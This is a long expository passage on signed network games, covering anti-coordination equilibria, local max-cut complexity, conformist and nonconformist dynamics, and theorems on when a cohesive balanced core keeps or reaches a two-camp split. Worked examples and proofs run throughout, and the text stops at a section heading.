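When neighbours want to differ, the frustration that remains depends on who is tied to whom. Yann Bramoullé studied such games on fixed networks in *Anti-coordination and social interactions* (2007), and argued that the shape of the network matters much more for their equilibria than it does when neighbours want to match. Two six-person networks show why. If everybody wants to match, unanimity is an equilibrium on both, as it is on any network. If everybody wants to differ, the equilibria depend on the ties. When all 15 pairs have ties, every division into three and three is an equilibrium. There are 20 of these, and each frustrates six ties. When the people form two groups of three,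 with ties only across the groups, the only equilibria are the two-camp profile and its reverse, and neither frustrates any tie.

### Finding an equilibrium in a large network

The spanning-tree test quickly decides whether the frustration index is zero. Finding the division with the least frustration is much harder because it includes the maximum-cut problem, which asks for a division of a weighted graph into two parts that maximizes the total weight of the ties between them. If every tie is hostile, the ties between the parts are exactly the satisfied ones. Max-Cut is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for it probably does not exist, as Michel and Scott (2023) note in *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut*.

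Friendly ties don't make the problem any harder than this, because we can replace each one with a new player whose only ties are hostile ones to the two friends, each with the same weight as the friendship. The new player can oppose both friends if they are in the same camp, but only one if they are in different camps. Separating the friends therefore still loses exactly the weight of their tie, and all ties are now hostile.

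The players, however, only need a profile that nobody wants to leave, not one that minimises total frustration. In a network of hostile ties, such a profile is a cut that no single move can improve, and *Local max-cut in smoothed polynomial time* (2016) identifies these cuts with the Nash equilibria of the party affiliation game. One way to find such a cut is to let players switch sides one at a time until nobody can gain by switching.

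Computer scientists study problems like this under the name PLS, for polynomial local search. *A Parameterized-Complexity Framework for Finding Local Optima* (Ganian, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) defines a problem as belonging to PLS if there are fast procedures for three tasks: producing a starting solution, computing the value of any solution, and either finding a better neighbouring solution or confirming that none exists. A signed game with two-way ties qualifies because we can start from any profile, compute Φ, and check each player in turn. A problem in PLS is PLS-complete if every other problem in the class translates into it quickly, so that a fast method for it would solve them all. Schäffer and Yannakakis proved in 1991 that local max-cut is PLS-complete, and most researchers believe that no fast method for it exists. Unlike in an ordinary search, a solution certainly exists, and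 the only question is how long it takes to find one.

Φ rises with every move, but each rise can be tiny compared with the total rise needed. Michel and Scott built networks in which this makes play extremely slow. They start with two players and add eight at a time. As the eight newcomers switch one after another, they make the earlier players go through their entire sequence of moves three times. With 164 players, play lasts about 21 billion moves. At every point before the end, exactly one player gains by moving, so changing the order of turns cannot shorten play. No player has more than four ties, but the strongest tie is $2^{64}$ times as strong as the weakest.

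*Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP* (Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy, 2026) collects the results for Max-Cut when the number of ties per player is limited. If no player has more than three ties, the number of moves grows at most with the square of the number of players, whatever the weights. With four ties, it can grow exponentially. With five, the problem is PLS-complete, but it is still open whether this holds with four.

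The extreme range of weights also matters. If there are m ties, all of strength 1, and no biases, then Φ lies between −m and m. Every move that benefits a player raises Φ by at least 2, so play ends after at most m moves. More generally, Ganian and colleagues show that local search remains manageable when the weights take only a few distinct values.

Finding a second equilibrium is hard even when all ties have the same strength. Kobayashi, Kurita and Yamaguchi (2025) prove in *Finding One Local Optimum Is Easy* that it is NP-hard to find two stable cuts in such a network, where two people may share several ties and a cut and its reverse count as one. Letting the players move can produce one stable division of a large network, but no quick general method is known for telling whether a different one exists.

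### Typical networks

Networks as contrived as Michel and Scott's are unlikely to occur by accident, and in practice single moves usually reach an equilibrium in reasonable time. Smoothed analysis tries to explain this by studying how long play lasts, on average or with high probability, when an adversary chooses the network and the weights and random noise then disturbs each weight slightly. A parameter φ describes the noise, and larger values allow less of it.

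Chen, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Smoothed complexity of local Max-Cut and binary Max-CSP*, proved the best bound known for networks of any shape. With n players, it is

$$\phi\, n^{O(\sqrt{\log n})} .$$

This grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential. The bounds are polynomial for networks in which every pair has a tie and for those in which nobody has more than about log n ties. Schwartzman (2023), in *Local Max-Cut on Sparse Graphs*, extended the polynomial bounds to networks that are sparse in every part, even if a few members have very many ties, and described a polynomial bound for all networks as a major open problem. For the party affiliation game, with friends as well as enemies, *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (2022) gives a bound on the expected number of best responses. This bound doubles with each extra tie the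 best-connected player has, so it is useful only when no player has many ties.

Noise is less reliable protection against long sequences of moves when players move in groups. In the six-player network, three players who changed sides together could escape an equilibrium that none of them could leave alone. Michel and Scott found that when up to three players can move together to raise the total value of the cut, some sequences of moves have a length exponential in $\sqrt{n}$, even if all weights are random and play starts from a random division. These sequences include joint moves where one of the three would have raised the value more by moving alone, so it is unclear whether sensibly chosen group moves can also be this slow.

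### Conformists and nonconformists

A tie can have opposite signs in its two directions when it joins a conformist and a nonconformist. A conformist chooses an action when enough of their neighbours have chosen it, and a nonconformist when few enough have. Ramazi, Riehl and Cao (2016) proved in *Networks of conforming or nonconforming individuals tend to reach satisfactory decisions* that a network made up entirely of conformists, or entirely of nonconformists, almost surely reaches an equilibrium. This holds for any mixture of thresholds, and even if some people update at the same time.

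The potential function explains why, at least when people update one at a time. If everyone counts all their neighbours equally and attention is mutual, the weights are +1 in both directions between two conformists and −1 in both directions between two nonconformists, and each person's threshold acts as a bias. A population of only conformists or only nonconformists is then a signed game with symmetric ties. Without mutual attention, people may never settle, as in the one-way ring of three nonconformists. A tie between a conformist and a nonconformist has weight +1 in one direction and −1 in the other, so it is a game of matching pennies.

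Whether the whole population then keeps moving depends on the numbers. Ramazi and Roohi (2022), in *Characterizing Oscillations in Heterogeneous Populations of Coordinators and Anticoordinators*, give an example with 42 people who can all see how many others have chosen action A. In one pattern, 7 people always choose A, 26 always choose B, and the other 9 keep switching. When few people choose A, some of the seven switching nonconformists choose it. Once ten others have chosen A, the two switching conformists choose it too. A is now too popular for the nonconformists, who drop it, and then the conformists drop it. The number choosing A moves between 7 and 12 without settling.

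The same 42 people also have an equilibrium and a second pattern of endless change. The starting point and the order of turns determine where they end up. Adding people who imitate others can remove the equilibrium. *Heterogeneous Mixed Populations of Coordinating, Anticoordinating, and Imitating Individuals* (2022) gives an example with no equilibrium, in which the number of people who cooperate keeps changing but stays between 25 and 32.

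These swings may matter less in large populations. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2023), in *From Discrete to Continuous Binary Best-Response Dynamics*, simulated one mixture of conformists and nonconformists in populations of 30 to 3,840 people, with 100 runs at each size. As the population grew, the highest and lowest long-run shares choosing A drew closer and eventually merged. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi also proved that the fluctuations in the share almost surely vanish as the population size goes to infinity, for any such mixture in which everyone responds to the population as a whole.

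That last condition matters because it means one person's choice hardly affects anyone else in a large population. When people respond only to a few neighbours, even a large population may never settle. For example, a thousand separate pairs playing matching pennies would keep switching for ever, although the share of people choosing +1 would stay close to a half.

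## A balanced core inside an unbalanced network

A network that is unbalanced as a whole can still contain a balanced part, which we call the core. We call all the other players outsiders. The ties within the core fit two camps, but its members may also be influenced by outsiders, who can pull a member to the wrong side. Vanelli and colleagues give conditions under which the whole game still has an equilibrium where the core keeps its two-camp split.

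### Six players, four of them balanced

In one of their examples, players 1 to 4 form the core, players 5 and 6 are the outsiders, and nobody has a bias. Each row below shows one core member's ties to the other three. The last two columns give the total strengths of that member's ties, ignoring signs.

| Player | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | Core ties | Ties to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
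| 1 | – | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | – | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | – | −2 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | 0 | – | 3 | 1 |

The positive weights all lie inside {1, 4} or {2, 3}, and the negative ones all lie between these two pairs, so the core is balanced, with τ = (1, −1, −1, 1). Some ties run only one way. For instance, player 3 is hostile to players 1 and 4, but neither cares about player 3.

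When the core plays τ, its members satisfy every core tie and earn 4, 3, 4 and 3 from one another. Players 5 and 6 can lower each of these payoffs by at most 1, whatever they play and whatever the signs of their ties to the core. The core members' total payoffs are therefore at least 3, 2, 3 and 2. Switching reverses the sign of a player's payoff, so no core member wants to switch.

Players 5 and 6 have no tie to each other, so each takes whichever side the core pulls it towards. To check this with numbers, we choose one of the many sets of ties that fit the totals in the table. In this example, player 5 is hostile to players 1 and 2, with weights −2 and −1, and each is hostile in return with weight −1. Player 6 is friendly to players 4 and 3, with weights 2 and 1, and each is friendly in return with weight 1. Players 1, 2 and 5 are then three mutual enemies, so the whole network is unbalanced.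 The payoffs in the profile (1, −1, −1, 1, −1, 1) are as follows.

| Player | Choice | From the core | From outsiders | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| 4 | +1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | −1 | 2 − 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | +1 | 2 − 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every payoff is positive, so every player would lose by switching alone, and the profile is an equilibrium. Vanelli and colleagues give the same equilibrium for their own version of the outside ties. Without biases, the reverse profile is an equilibrium too.

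The check on the core used only the strengths of its ties. Vanelli and colleagues note that one can reach the conclusion without knowing who belongs to which camp, as long as the core is balanced.

### The theorem and its proof

Let R be the core and S the outsiders. For a core member i, let $w_i^R$ be the total strength of its ties to other core members and $w_i^S$ the total strength of its ties to outsiders. Theorem 1 of Vanelli and colleagues has two conditions:

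1. Every core member i satisfies $w_i^R + \tau_i h_i \geq w_i^S$.
2. If the core's choices are fixed at τ, the game among the outsiders has an equilibrium.

When both conditions hold, the whole game has an equilibrium in which the core plays τ. In the first condition, $\tau_i h_i$ is the member's bias towards its camp's choice. If the member leans the other way, this term is negative and makes the condition harder to meet. We call a core that meets the first condition cohesive.

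Vanelli and colleagues prove the theorem by relabelling the core so that all its ties become friendly. A direct proof is just as short. Fix the core at τ and let the outsiders play an equilibrium z of their own game, which exists by the second condition. Every outsider is then playing a best response, and only the core is left to check. The payoff to core member i is

$$\tau_i h_i + w_i^R + \tau_i \sum_{j \in S} W_{ij} z_j \;\geq\; \tau_i h_i + w_i^R - w_i^S \;\geq\; 0 .$$

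The first inequality holds because i's payoff from the outsiders is lowest when all of i's ties to them are frustrated, and the second inequality is the first condition. A player whose payoff is not negative cannot gain by switching, so τ and z together form an equilibrium.

An equilibrium usually requires everyone's choices to fit everyone else's at once, but a cohesive core lets us settle them in order. The core members choose their sides first, the outsiders respond, and no core member then has a reason to switch.

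The first condition depends only on how core members feel about outsiders. Outsiders' feelings about the core, whether positive or negative and however strong, affect only the second condition. If the core is cohesive for both τ and −τ, the theorem can give two equilibria, with the camps switching sides between them. A core with no biased members that is cohesive for either τ or −τ is cohesive for both.

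### Outsiders who can settle

Once the core's choices are fixed, they act on each outsider j like an additional bias of $\sum_{i \in R} W_{ji} \tau_i$, and the outsiders play a smaller signed game among themselves. As we saw earlier, such a game has an equilibrium whatever the biases, and so however the core influences the outsiders, if its ties are two-way and equal or if they are balanced. Vanelli and colleagues state these two cases as corollaries of their theorem.

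Neither corollary requires the ties between the core and the outsiders to be equal, or even to have the same sign, in both directions. This helps with mixtures of conformists and nonconformists, where every tie between the two types is a game of matching pennies and so has opposite signs in its two directions. Suppose attention is mutual and the conformists are the core. The core is then balanced, with one camp empty, and the nonconformists' ties to one another are two-way and equal. If the conformists are cohesive, the theorem gives an equilibrium in which they all agree.

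*Robustness of Nash Equilibria in Network Games* (2020) covered that special case first. It showed that a cohesive set of conformists guarantees at least two equilibria when ties are mutual. In slides for the talk *On mixed network coordination/anticoordination games*, Vanelli (2023) used three six-player networks to show how much the equilibria depend on who is tied to whom. The first has equilibria in which the conformists agree, the second has equilibria in which they disagree, and the third has no equilibrium. The later theorem also covers cores with two hostile camps and ties that run one way.

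### Morris's cohesive groups

The first condition comes from work on how new behaviour spreads. In *Contagion* (2000), the economist Stephen Morris considered an infinite population in which everyone wants to match their neighbours. A player takes up a new action when at least a share q of its neighbours have done so. Morris called a group p-cohesive if every member has at least a share p of its neighbours inside the group. Suppose a group still uses the old action and each member has more than a share 1 − q of its neighbours inside the group. Then, even if everyone outside adopts the new action, less than a share q of each member's neighbours use it, so nobody in the group ever switches.

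A group's cohesion is the smallest share of neighbours that any member has inside the group. If players stand in a line and each one's neighbours are the two next to it, a group of a thousand consecutive players is only ½-cohesive, because the player at each end has one of its two neighbours outside. The arrangement of ties matters more than the group's size. In another of Morris's examples, each region has m people who are all neighbours of one another, and each person also has one neighbour in each of the two adjacent regions. Two adjacent regions together are m/(m + 1)-cohesive. With ten people to a region, everyone in this group of only twenty has ten of their eleven neighbours inside it.

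For players without biases, the condition of Vanelli and colleagues is Morris's with p = ½. The total strength of player i's ties is $w_i = w_i^R + w_i^S$, so $w_i^R \geq w_i^S$ means that at least half of that strength lies inside the core. The signs of the ties don't matter. When a core plays τ, an enemy in the other camp gives a member as much reason to stick with τ as an equally strong friend in its own camp. A friend outside the core is also as much of a threat as an equally strong enemy outside it, since the friend could join the opposite camp and the enemy could join the member's own.

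Biases do the work of Morris's threshold q. If we divide the first condition by $w_i$ and rearrange it, we get

$$\frac{w_i^R}{w_i} \geq \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\tau_i h_i}{2 w_i} .$$

A member with ten ties of strength 1 and no bias needs five of them inside the core. With a bias of 4 towards its camp's choice it needs three, and with a bias of 4 against it, seven.

Morris also fixed some players' actions first and then let the rest respond. An equilibrium in which both actions survive exists exactly when the population contains two separate groups, one q-cohesive and the other (1 − q)-cohesive. In the construction, one group plays the new action and the other plays the old one. The remaining players then switch to the new action one at a time whenever it suits them, and those who never switch are content with the old one.

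### When cohesion is necessary

The core's split survives every possible choice by the outsiders exactly when the core is cohesive. To see why cohesion is necessary, suppose that core member i fails the condition. Let every outsider whom i likes choose $-\tau_i$, and every outsider whom i dislikes choose $\tau_i$. Then all of i's outside ties are frustrated, and i leaves its camp because its payoff, $w_i^R + \tau_i h_i - w_i^S$, is negative.

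An equilibrium requires less, because the outsiders choose sides for their own reasons and may help the core. In both equilibria of the previous section's triangle of unequal enemies, for example, players 1 and 3 choose the same side and player 2 chooses the other. Any two of these players form a balanced core, with the third as the outsider.

| Core | Strength of core tie | Ties to the outsider | Cohesive | In equilibrium |
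|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 | yes | split |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 and 1 | no | split |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 3 and 2 | no | same side |

Players 2 and 3 are not a cohesive core, because player 2's enmity with player 1 is stronger than its enmity with player 3. They still take opposite sides in every equilibrium, because player 1 sides with player 3. If player 1 joined player 2's side, player 2 would get 2 − 3 = −1 and would switch to player 3's side. Player 1's own strong enmity with player 2 keeps it from joining player 2's side.

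Vanelli and colleagues leave necessary conditions for an equilibrium to future work. These will probably be harder to state. The cores in the second and third rows of the table both fail the same test, but only one of them splits, so a test that is both necessary and sufficient must also account for the outsiders' preferences.

### A split core among restless outsiders

The second condition can fail while the first holds. Vanelli and colleagues give the one-way ring of three enemies as an example, but the ring fails the first condition, as matching pennies does. Each player in the ring cares only about the next one, so any core smaller than the whole ring has a member whose only tie leads outside the core. The whole ring cannot be the core either, because it is not balanced.

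Only the second condition fails in the following network of four players. Players 1 and 2 are enemies, with a weight of −2 in each direction. Player 1 also has a weight of 1 towards player 3, and player 2 has a weight of 1 towards player 4. Players 3 and 4 ignore the core and play matching pennies, with player 3 trying to match and player 4 trying to differ. The core {1, 2} is strictly cohesive because each member's weight inside the core has size 2, while its weight outside has size 1. But players 3 and 4 never both play a best response, so the whole game has no equilibrium.

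Now put player 1 at +1 and player 2 at −1. Player 1 gets 3 while player 3 plays +1 and 1 while player 3 plays −1. Player 2 gets 3 while player 4 plays −1 and 1 while player 4 plays +1. As the outsiders go round their four profiles, starting with both at +1, the core's payoffs run through (3, 1), (3, 3), (1, 3) and (1, 1). They are never negative, so neither enemy ever moves. The core stays polarised for good in a network that never comes to rest. (Whether play that starts with the core on one side would end in the split is a separate matter.)

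Strict cohesion matters here because if the weights towards the outsiders were 2 instead of 1, player 1 would be indifferent whenever player 3 opposed it, and might switch sides.

A small change gives this game an equilibrium. Suppose that player 3 also likes player 1, with weight 2. Once the core is fixed, this tie gives player 3 a bias of 2 towards +1. We can then apply the theorem again, to the outsiders' game, with player 3 as a core of one. Player 3 has no ties within this core, but its bias alone outweighs its tie of 1 to player 4, so the condition holds (0 + 2 ≥ 1). Player 4 is then the only player left, and its best choice is −1. The whole game therefore has the equilibrium (1, −1, 1, −1), although the outsiders' ties to each other are neither balanced nor equal.

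### Pruning a balanced group

If some members of a balanced group fail the first condition, a smaller group inside it may still pass. To look for one, we remove a member who fails and check the rest again, since their ties to the removed member now count as ties to an outsider and may cause them to fail. We repeat this until everyone left passes or nobody is left.

For example, five players with no biases form a balanced group. Players 1 and 2 are friends (weight 3), and both are enemies of player 3 (weight −2 each). Player 3 is a friend of player 4 (weight 3), who is an enemy of player 5 (weight −2). All these ties run both ways. Ties outside the group have a total strength of 1 for each of the first three players, 2 for player 4 and 3 for player 5. Each entry below gives a player's ties inside the current group, then its ties outside.

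| Player | Start | After removing 5 | After removing 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 1 | 5, 1 | 5, 1 |
| 2 | 5, 1 | 5, 1 | 5, 1 |
| 3 | 7, 1 | 7, 1 | 4, 4 |
| 4 | 5, 2 | 3, 4 | – |
| 5 | 2, 3 | – | – |

Player 5 fails the test at the start. Player 4 passes easily while player 5 is in the group but fails once player 5 is removed. Players 1, 2 and 3 then form a cohesive core, with 1 and 2 in one camp and 3 in the other.

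Pruning always leaves the largest subgroup that meets the condition. To prove this, let C be any subgroup that meets it, and suppose that pruning removes some members of C. Let i be the first of them removed. Just before i's removal, the current group B still contains all of C, so i has at least as much tie strength inside B as inside C, and at most as much outside B as outside C. Since i meets the condition in C, i also meets it in B, and pruning would not have removed i. So pruning never removes a member of C, and the final group contains every subgroup that meets the condition. Since the final group also meets the condition, it is the largest such subgroup, regardless of the order in which we remove the members who fail.

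Morris applied the same reasoning to matching games. If everyone outside a group adopts a new action and it spreads inward, the players who switch are the ones that pruning removes. Members of a cohesive subgroup never switch, and all the players who keep the old action together form a cohesive subgroup.

Pruning a group of n players takes at most n removals, so it is quick even in large networks. When players have biases, the result depends on which camp plays +1, so we need to prune once for τ and once for −τ. If the group has several pieces with no ties between them, we should also try reversing each one separately.

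A core can survive on an exact tie, as player 3 does with 4 against 4. If we require strict cohesion, we must remove player 3 as well. Players 1 and 2 are then left with 3 inside and 3 outside, so we must remove them too, and nobody remains. An empty result also doesn't rule out a polarised equilibrium. In the triangle of unequal enemies, pruning the pair of players 2 and 3 leaves nobody, yet players 2 and 3 split in every equilibrium.

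### Why a good starting group is hard to find

Pruning needs a balanced group to start from, and the result depends on which one is chosen. In the triangle of unequal enemies, all three pairs are balanced, but pruning leaves {1, 2} intact and reduces each of the other two to the empty set.

Cohesion and balance behave differently when groups merge. Suppose two cohesive groups have the same τ on their shared members, and their union is balanced under that τ. The union is then cohesive too, because merging only turns outside ties into inside ones, so each balanced group has one largest cohesive subgroup for a given τ. Merging two balanced groups, however, can produce an unbalanced one. Players 1 and 2 are balanced and so are players 2 and 3, but all three together are not. A network can therefore contain many overlapping balanced groups that cannot merge, and need not have one that contains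 all the others.

Finding the largest balanced group is NP-hard, even when all ties are hostile, two-way and equally strong. In that case, a balanced group is one that splits into two sets with ties only between them, and finding the largest such group is a well-known NP-hard problem. The largest balanced group may also be a poor choice of core, because its members can have most of their ties outside it.

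We could ask instead whether a network contains any cohesive core at all. This is also NP-hard if ties can run one way, because such a network can encode the satisfiability problem. That problem asks whether some choice of true or false for each of a list of statements meets a set of requirements, each of the form "at least one of these three must hold". The encoding relies on the rule that, without biases, a core member needs at least half of its tie strength inside the core:

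- A player with a single tie needs that neighbour in the core.
- A player with two equal ties needs at least one of the two neighbours.
- A player with three equal ties, one of them to somebody who can never belong to a core, needs both of the others. Two players who care only about each other, with opposite signs, can never belong to one, because each would need the other and the pair is unbalanced.

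For each statement, we add one player for "true" and one for "false", and join them by a weak tie whose sign is different in each direction. A balanced core can then contain at most one of them. We use the three rules to connect these players to others who represent the requirements, so that anyone in a core needs, directly or through others, every requirement to hold. A cohesive core then exists exactly when the requirements can all be met.

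These results concern the worst case, and a particular network may have an obvious core, such as two long-standing alliances. Searches for balanced groups in large datasets, however, generally return a good group without proof that it is the best. Checking a proposed core's balance and cohesion takes little more than the spanning-tree test and one sum for each member. The second condition is also easy to verify if the outsiders' ties are two-way and equal, or balanced. For other outsiders, deciding whether their game has an equilibrium can itself be a hard problem.

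## Whether play ends in the core's split from any starting point

A cohesive core that reaches its two-camp split can stay there, but players who start elsewhere may never reach it. In the balanced six-player network with hostile ties of weight −1, for example, nobody switches sides if everybody starts on the same one. Vanelli and colleagues give conditions under which play can bring a core to its split from any starting point.

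### Paths, reachable sets and closed sets

A best-response path is a sequence of profiles in which one player at a time changes its action, and each new action is a best response to the others' current actions. The player who changes action may gain or be indifferent. A set of profiles is reachable if every starting profile has a best-response path leading into the set. It is closed if no best-response path leads out of it. A set that is both reachable and closed is globally stable.

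Suppose Ann wants to match Ben, and Ben does not care what Ann plays. If Ben is biased towards +1, the only equilibrium is that both play +1. From any start, Ben can move to +1 and Ann can follow. Neither then has a reason to move, so this equilibrium is a globally stable set. If Ben has no bias, both unanimous profiles are equilibria. Ann can always reach one of them in a single move, but the pair of equilibria is not closed, because Ben is indifferent and may switch again, leaving Ann mismatched.

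Suppose players take turns at random and an indifferent player sometimes switches. Play then enters a globally stable set with probability 1, because there are finitely many profiles and some chance of reaching the set from each. Once there, it stays. If a set is reachable but not closed, play keeps returning to it but may keep leaving. If indifferent players always stay put, play stops at the first equilibrium it reaches.

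### Two trios that never agree

In one example from Vanelli and colleagues, players 1 to 7 form a core with only friendly ties, and player 8 is the outsider. The game has two equilibria, and in both, the seven core members agree and player 8 takes the other side. But players 1, 2 and 3 are influenced only by each other, as are players 5, 6 and 7. If the two trios start on opposite sides, they stay there, and play never reaches an equilibrium.

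This happens when each trio member likes the other two, player 4 likes players 3, 5 and 8, and player 8 dislikes player 4, all with strength 1. When the trios agree, their pull on player 4 outweighs player 8's, so player 4 joins them and player 8 opposes player 4. When the trios disagree, their pulls cancel, so player 4 tries to match player 8 while player 8 tries to differ from player 4, and they play matching pennies forever. The core is cohesive because player 4's ties have total strength 2 inside it and 1 outside, and the trios have no outside ties. Cohesion therefore guarantees that the equilibria exist, but not that play can reach them from every starting point.

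The trios can pay some attention to other players. If player 3 also liked player 4 with weight 1, its two friends in the trio would still outweigh player 4. *Equilibria and learning dynamics in mixed network coordination/anti-coordination games* (Arditti, Como and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with ten players in which all attention is mutual. Two groups of four that start on opposite sides also keep that game from ever reaching an equilibrium.

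### Indecomposable cores

The core of seven gets stuck because there is a way to cut it in two that no member is sure to undo. A core is indecomposable if there is no such cut. Take a friendly core without biases and cut it into two groups, neither of them empty. Let member i have ties of total strength $w_i^{\text{own}}$ to its own group, $w_i^{\text{other}}$ to the other group, and $w_i^S$ to the outsiders. It gains by crossing, whatever the outsiders do, exactly when

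$$w_i^{\text{own}} + w_i^S < w_i^{\text{other}} ,$$

which means that more than half of all its tie strength leads to the other group. The core is indecomposable if every cut has at least one such member. With biases, we add $h_i$ to the left side for a member playing +1 and subtract it for a member playing −1.

The core is cohesive if outsiders cannot pull a member away once it is united, and indecomposable if they cannot keep it divided.

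Vanelli and colleagues compare two networks, which we call A and B, each with a friendly core of four. In both, the members' core ties have total strengths 4, 3, 3 and 3. The table gives one set of core ties that fits these totals, along with the strength of each member's ties to outsiders.

| Player | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | Outsiders in A | Outsiders in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
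| 2 | 1 | – | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 |

In network A, player 1 also has a bias of 2 towards +1, and player 4 has a bias of 1 towards −1. A core member who is alone on one side always wants to rejoin the others, because its core ties outweigh its bias and outside ties combined. If the core is divided two against two, player 3 is on the same side as one friend and opposite two. It has no bias or outside ties, so it switches sides. The core of A is therefore indecomposable, and play ends with all four members in agreement.

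In network B nobody has a bias, and the outside ties again add up to 4, but now every core member has one. One possible split puts players 1 and 4 on one side and players 2 and 3 on the other. Player 3's ties have a total strength of 1 to its own group, 2 to the other group, and 1 to outsiders, so it can stay on its side if an outsider joins it. The other three members need less help. If each core member has an outside friend who cares only about that member and copies it, this split is an equilibrium, even though all four core members like one another and agreement is an equilibrium too.

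Vanelli and colleagues call the divided equilibrium strict, meaning that every player would lose by switching. But the weights they report for what appears to be the same core leave player 3 indifferent, with a pull of 1 + 1 to stay and 2 to switch. If player 3 switched, player 2 would be left alone and would follow, and the core would agree. Raising the weight of player 3's outside tie from 1 to 1.1 would make the equilibrium strict and the division permanent.

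### From friendly cores to balanced ones

The same results apply to a core with two hostile camps after switching one camp. Agreement in the relabelled core corresponds to the two-camp profile τ or its reverse, −τ, in the original core. A cut separates the members playing τ from those playing −τ. Without biases, the test uses only tie strengths, as the cohesion test does.

The balanced core of four in the previous section's six-player network passes this test. Each member has ties of strength 1 to outsiders and at least 3 to the core, so a member cut off alone always wants to switch sides. The remaining cuts are listed below.

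| Cut | Member who crosses | Strength across | Own group + outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 4 | 3 | 0 + 1 |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 1 | 4 | 0 + 1 |
| {1, 4} and {2, 3} | 3 | 3 | 1 + 1 |

The last cut separates the two camps. If one camp plays its part in τ and the other plays its part in −τ, all four members are on the same side under the original labels. Player 3 is then on a side with two enemies and one friend, so it leaves.

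### The convergence theorem and its proof

Theorem 2 of Vanelli and colleagues applies to a balanced core R that is indecomposable and in which every member satisfies

$$w_i^R - |h_i| > w_i^S .$$

This is strict cohesion for both τ and −τ. It must hold for both because the core may end up at either. The theorem has two conclusions, each with its own assumption about the outsiders. Both assumptions concern the game the outsiders play among themselves when the core is fixed at τ and when it is fixed at −τ.

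- If the outsiders can reach an equilibrium of their game from every start, then the equilibria of the whole game in which the core plays τ or −τ form a reachable set.
- If the outsiders' game has a globally stable set of equilibria, then so does the whole game, and the core plays τ or −τ in all of them.

In the proof, the core moves before the outsiders do. The key lemma, from Arditti and colleagues' study of robust coordination, is that an indecomposable friendly core of n members can always reach agreement in at most n moves, each of which benefits the mover whatever the outsiders play.

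To prove the lemma, we start from any profile and suppose that the outsiders push each core member as hard as they can to stay where it is. If this push stays constant, the core members play a matching game with fixed biases. Since the core is indecomposable, this game has no equilibrium in which the core is divided. The two-phase procedure for friendly networks, which moves members first up to +1 and then down to −1, ends at an equilibrium, so all members end at +1 or all end at −1.

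If the core members end at +1, the downward phase changed nothing, so the upward moves alone united the core. If they end at −1, downward moves alone would have been enough from the start, because skipping the upward moves leaves fewer members at +1, which makes each move down at least as attractive. Either way, the core can unite with each member moving at most once, all in the same direction. Each of these moves goes against the imaginary push, so replacing that push with the real outsiders can only make the move more attractive.

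Once the core has united, strict cohesion keeps it united, and the outsiders can play their own game until they reach an equilibrium.

The six-player network shows both stages. Suppose that all six players start at +1, with the outside ties we chose in the previous section.

1. Player 3 gets −2 from the core and 1 from its friend, player 6, so it moves to −1.
2. Player 2 now has its friend on the other side and its enemy, player 1, on its own side. It moves to −1, and the core is at τ.
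3. Player 5 dislikes player 1 more than player 2, so it moves to −1.

Player 6 has no reason to move, and the game is at an equilibrium. Player 1 would also have gained by moving at the start. If it had gone first, player 4 could have followed, and each camp would have ended up on the other side. The theorem guarantees the split, but which camp gets which side can depend on the order of moves.

### Reachable or stable: the outsiders decide

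Vanelli and colleagues show, as a corollary, that the polarised equilibria are reachable if the outsiders' ties to one another are balanced. A second corollary is that if those ties are two-way and equal, the game has a globally stable set of polarised equilibria.

The second corollary is stronger because, with the core fixed, two-way outsiders have a potential function Φ, which stays the same when an indifferent player switches. Once no path can raise Φ, only indifferent players can move, and every profile they can reach is an equilibrium.

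Balanced outsiders with one-way ties may have no such function. In another example from Vanelli and colleagues, the core is again friendly, with totals of 4, 3, 3 and 3 inside and 2, 2, 0 and 1 outside, so it is strictly cohesive and indecomposable. The two outsiders are players 5 and 6. When the core agrees, player 5 is indifferent between the two sides, as it would be if it had a friend and an equally strong enemy in the core. Player 6 strictly prefers the side that player 5 is not on. Play can reach an equilibrium from every start, but player 5 may then switch sides without changing its payoff. The two outsiders are then on the same side, so player 6 wants to move and the new profile is not an equilibrium. Once player 6 moves, the game is at an equilibrium again until player 5 next switches.

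The core never moves during this. If player 5 disliked player 6 as much as player 6 dislikes player 5, player 5 would no longer be indifferent, and the equilibria would be strict. Even without that change, play stops if indifferent players stay put.

### Outside influence that keeps changing

The outsiders can change their actions while the core is settling, because each move in the lemma is a gain whatever the outsiders are playing at that moment. Arditti and colleagues used this to study friendly networks under an outside influence that varies over time within fixed limits. They proved that play reaches agreement with probability 1 from every start, under every such influence, exactly when the network is indecomposable for those limits. If the network is not indecomposable, some constant influence within the limits makes a divided profile an equilibrium.

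This settles a question left open by the example of two enemies whose outsiders play matching pennies forever. A core of two has only one cut, and each enemy has a strength of 2 across that cut and 1 to the outsiders. So if the enemies start on the same side, the first to take a turn switches sides, and the two then stay apart, although the outsiders never settle.

Players who reach agreement may not keep it. Arditti and colleagues describe seven players with friendly ties, of whom only player 1 feels any outside influence. Player 1's ties have strength 3, and player 2 cares only about player 1. Each of the other five has ties of total strength 3, at least 2 of which goes to lower-numbered players. Player 1's action can therefore spread to the others in order, and the network is indecomposable however strong the outside influence on player 1.

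- If the influence always stays between −3 and 3, the group settles on one side for good.
- If it always exceeds 3, everyone ends at +1.
- If it can go beyond 3 in both directions, a suitable sequence of influences drives the whole group back and forth between the two sides for ever.

Strict cohesion rules out the last of these.

### Necessary conditions, checks and speed

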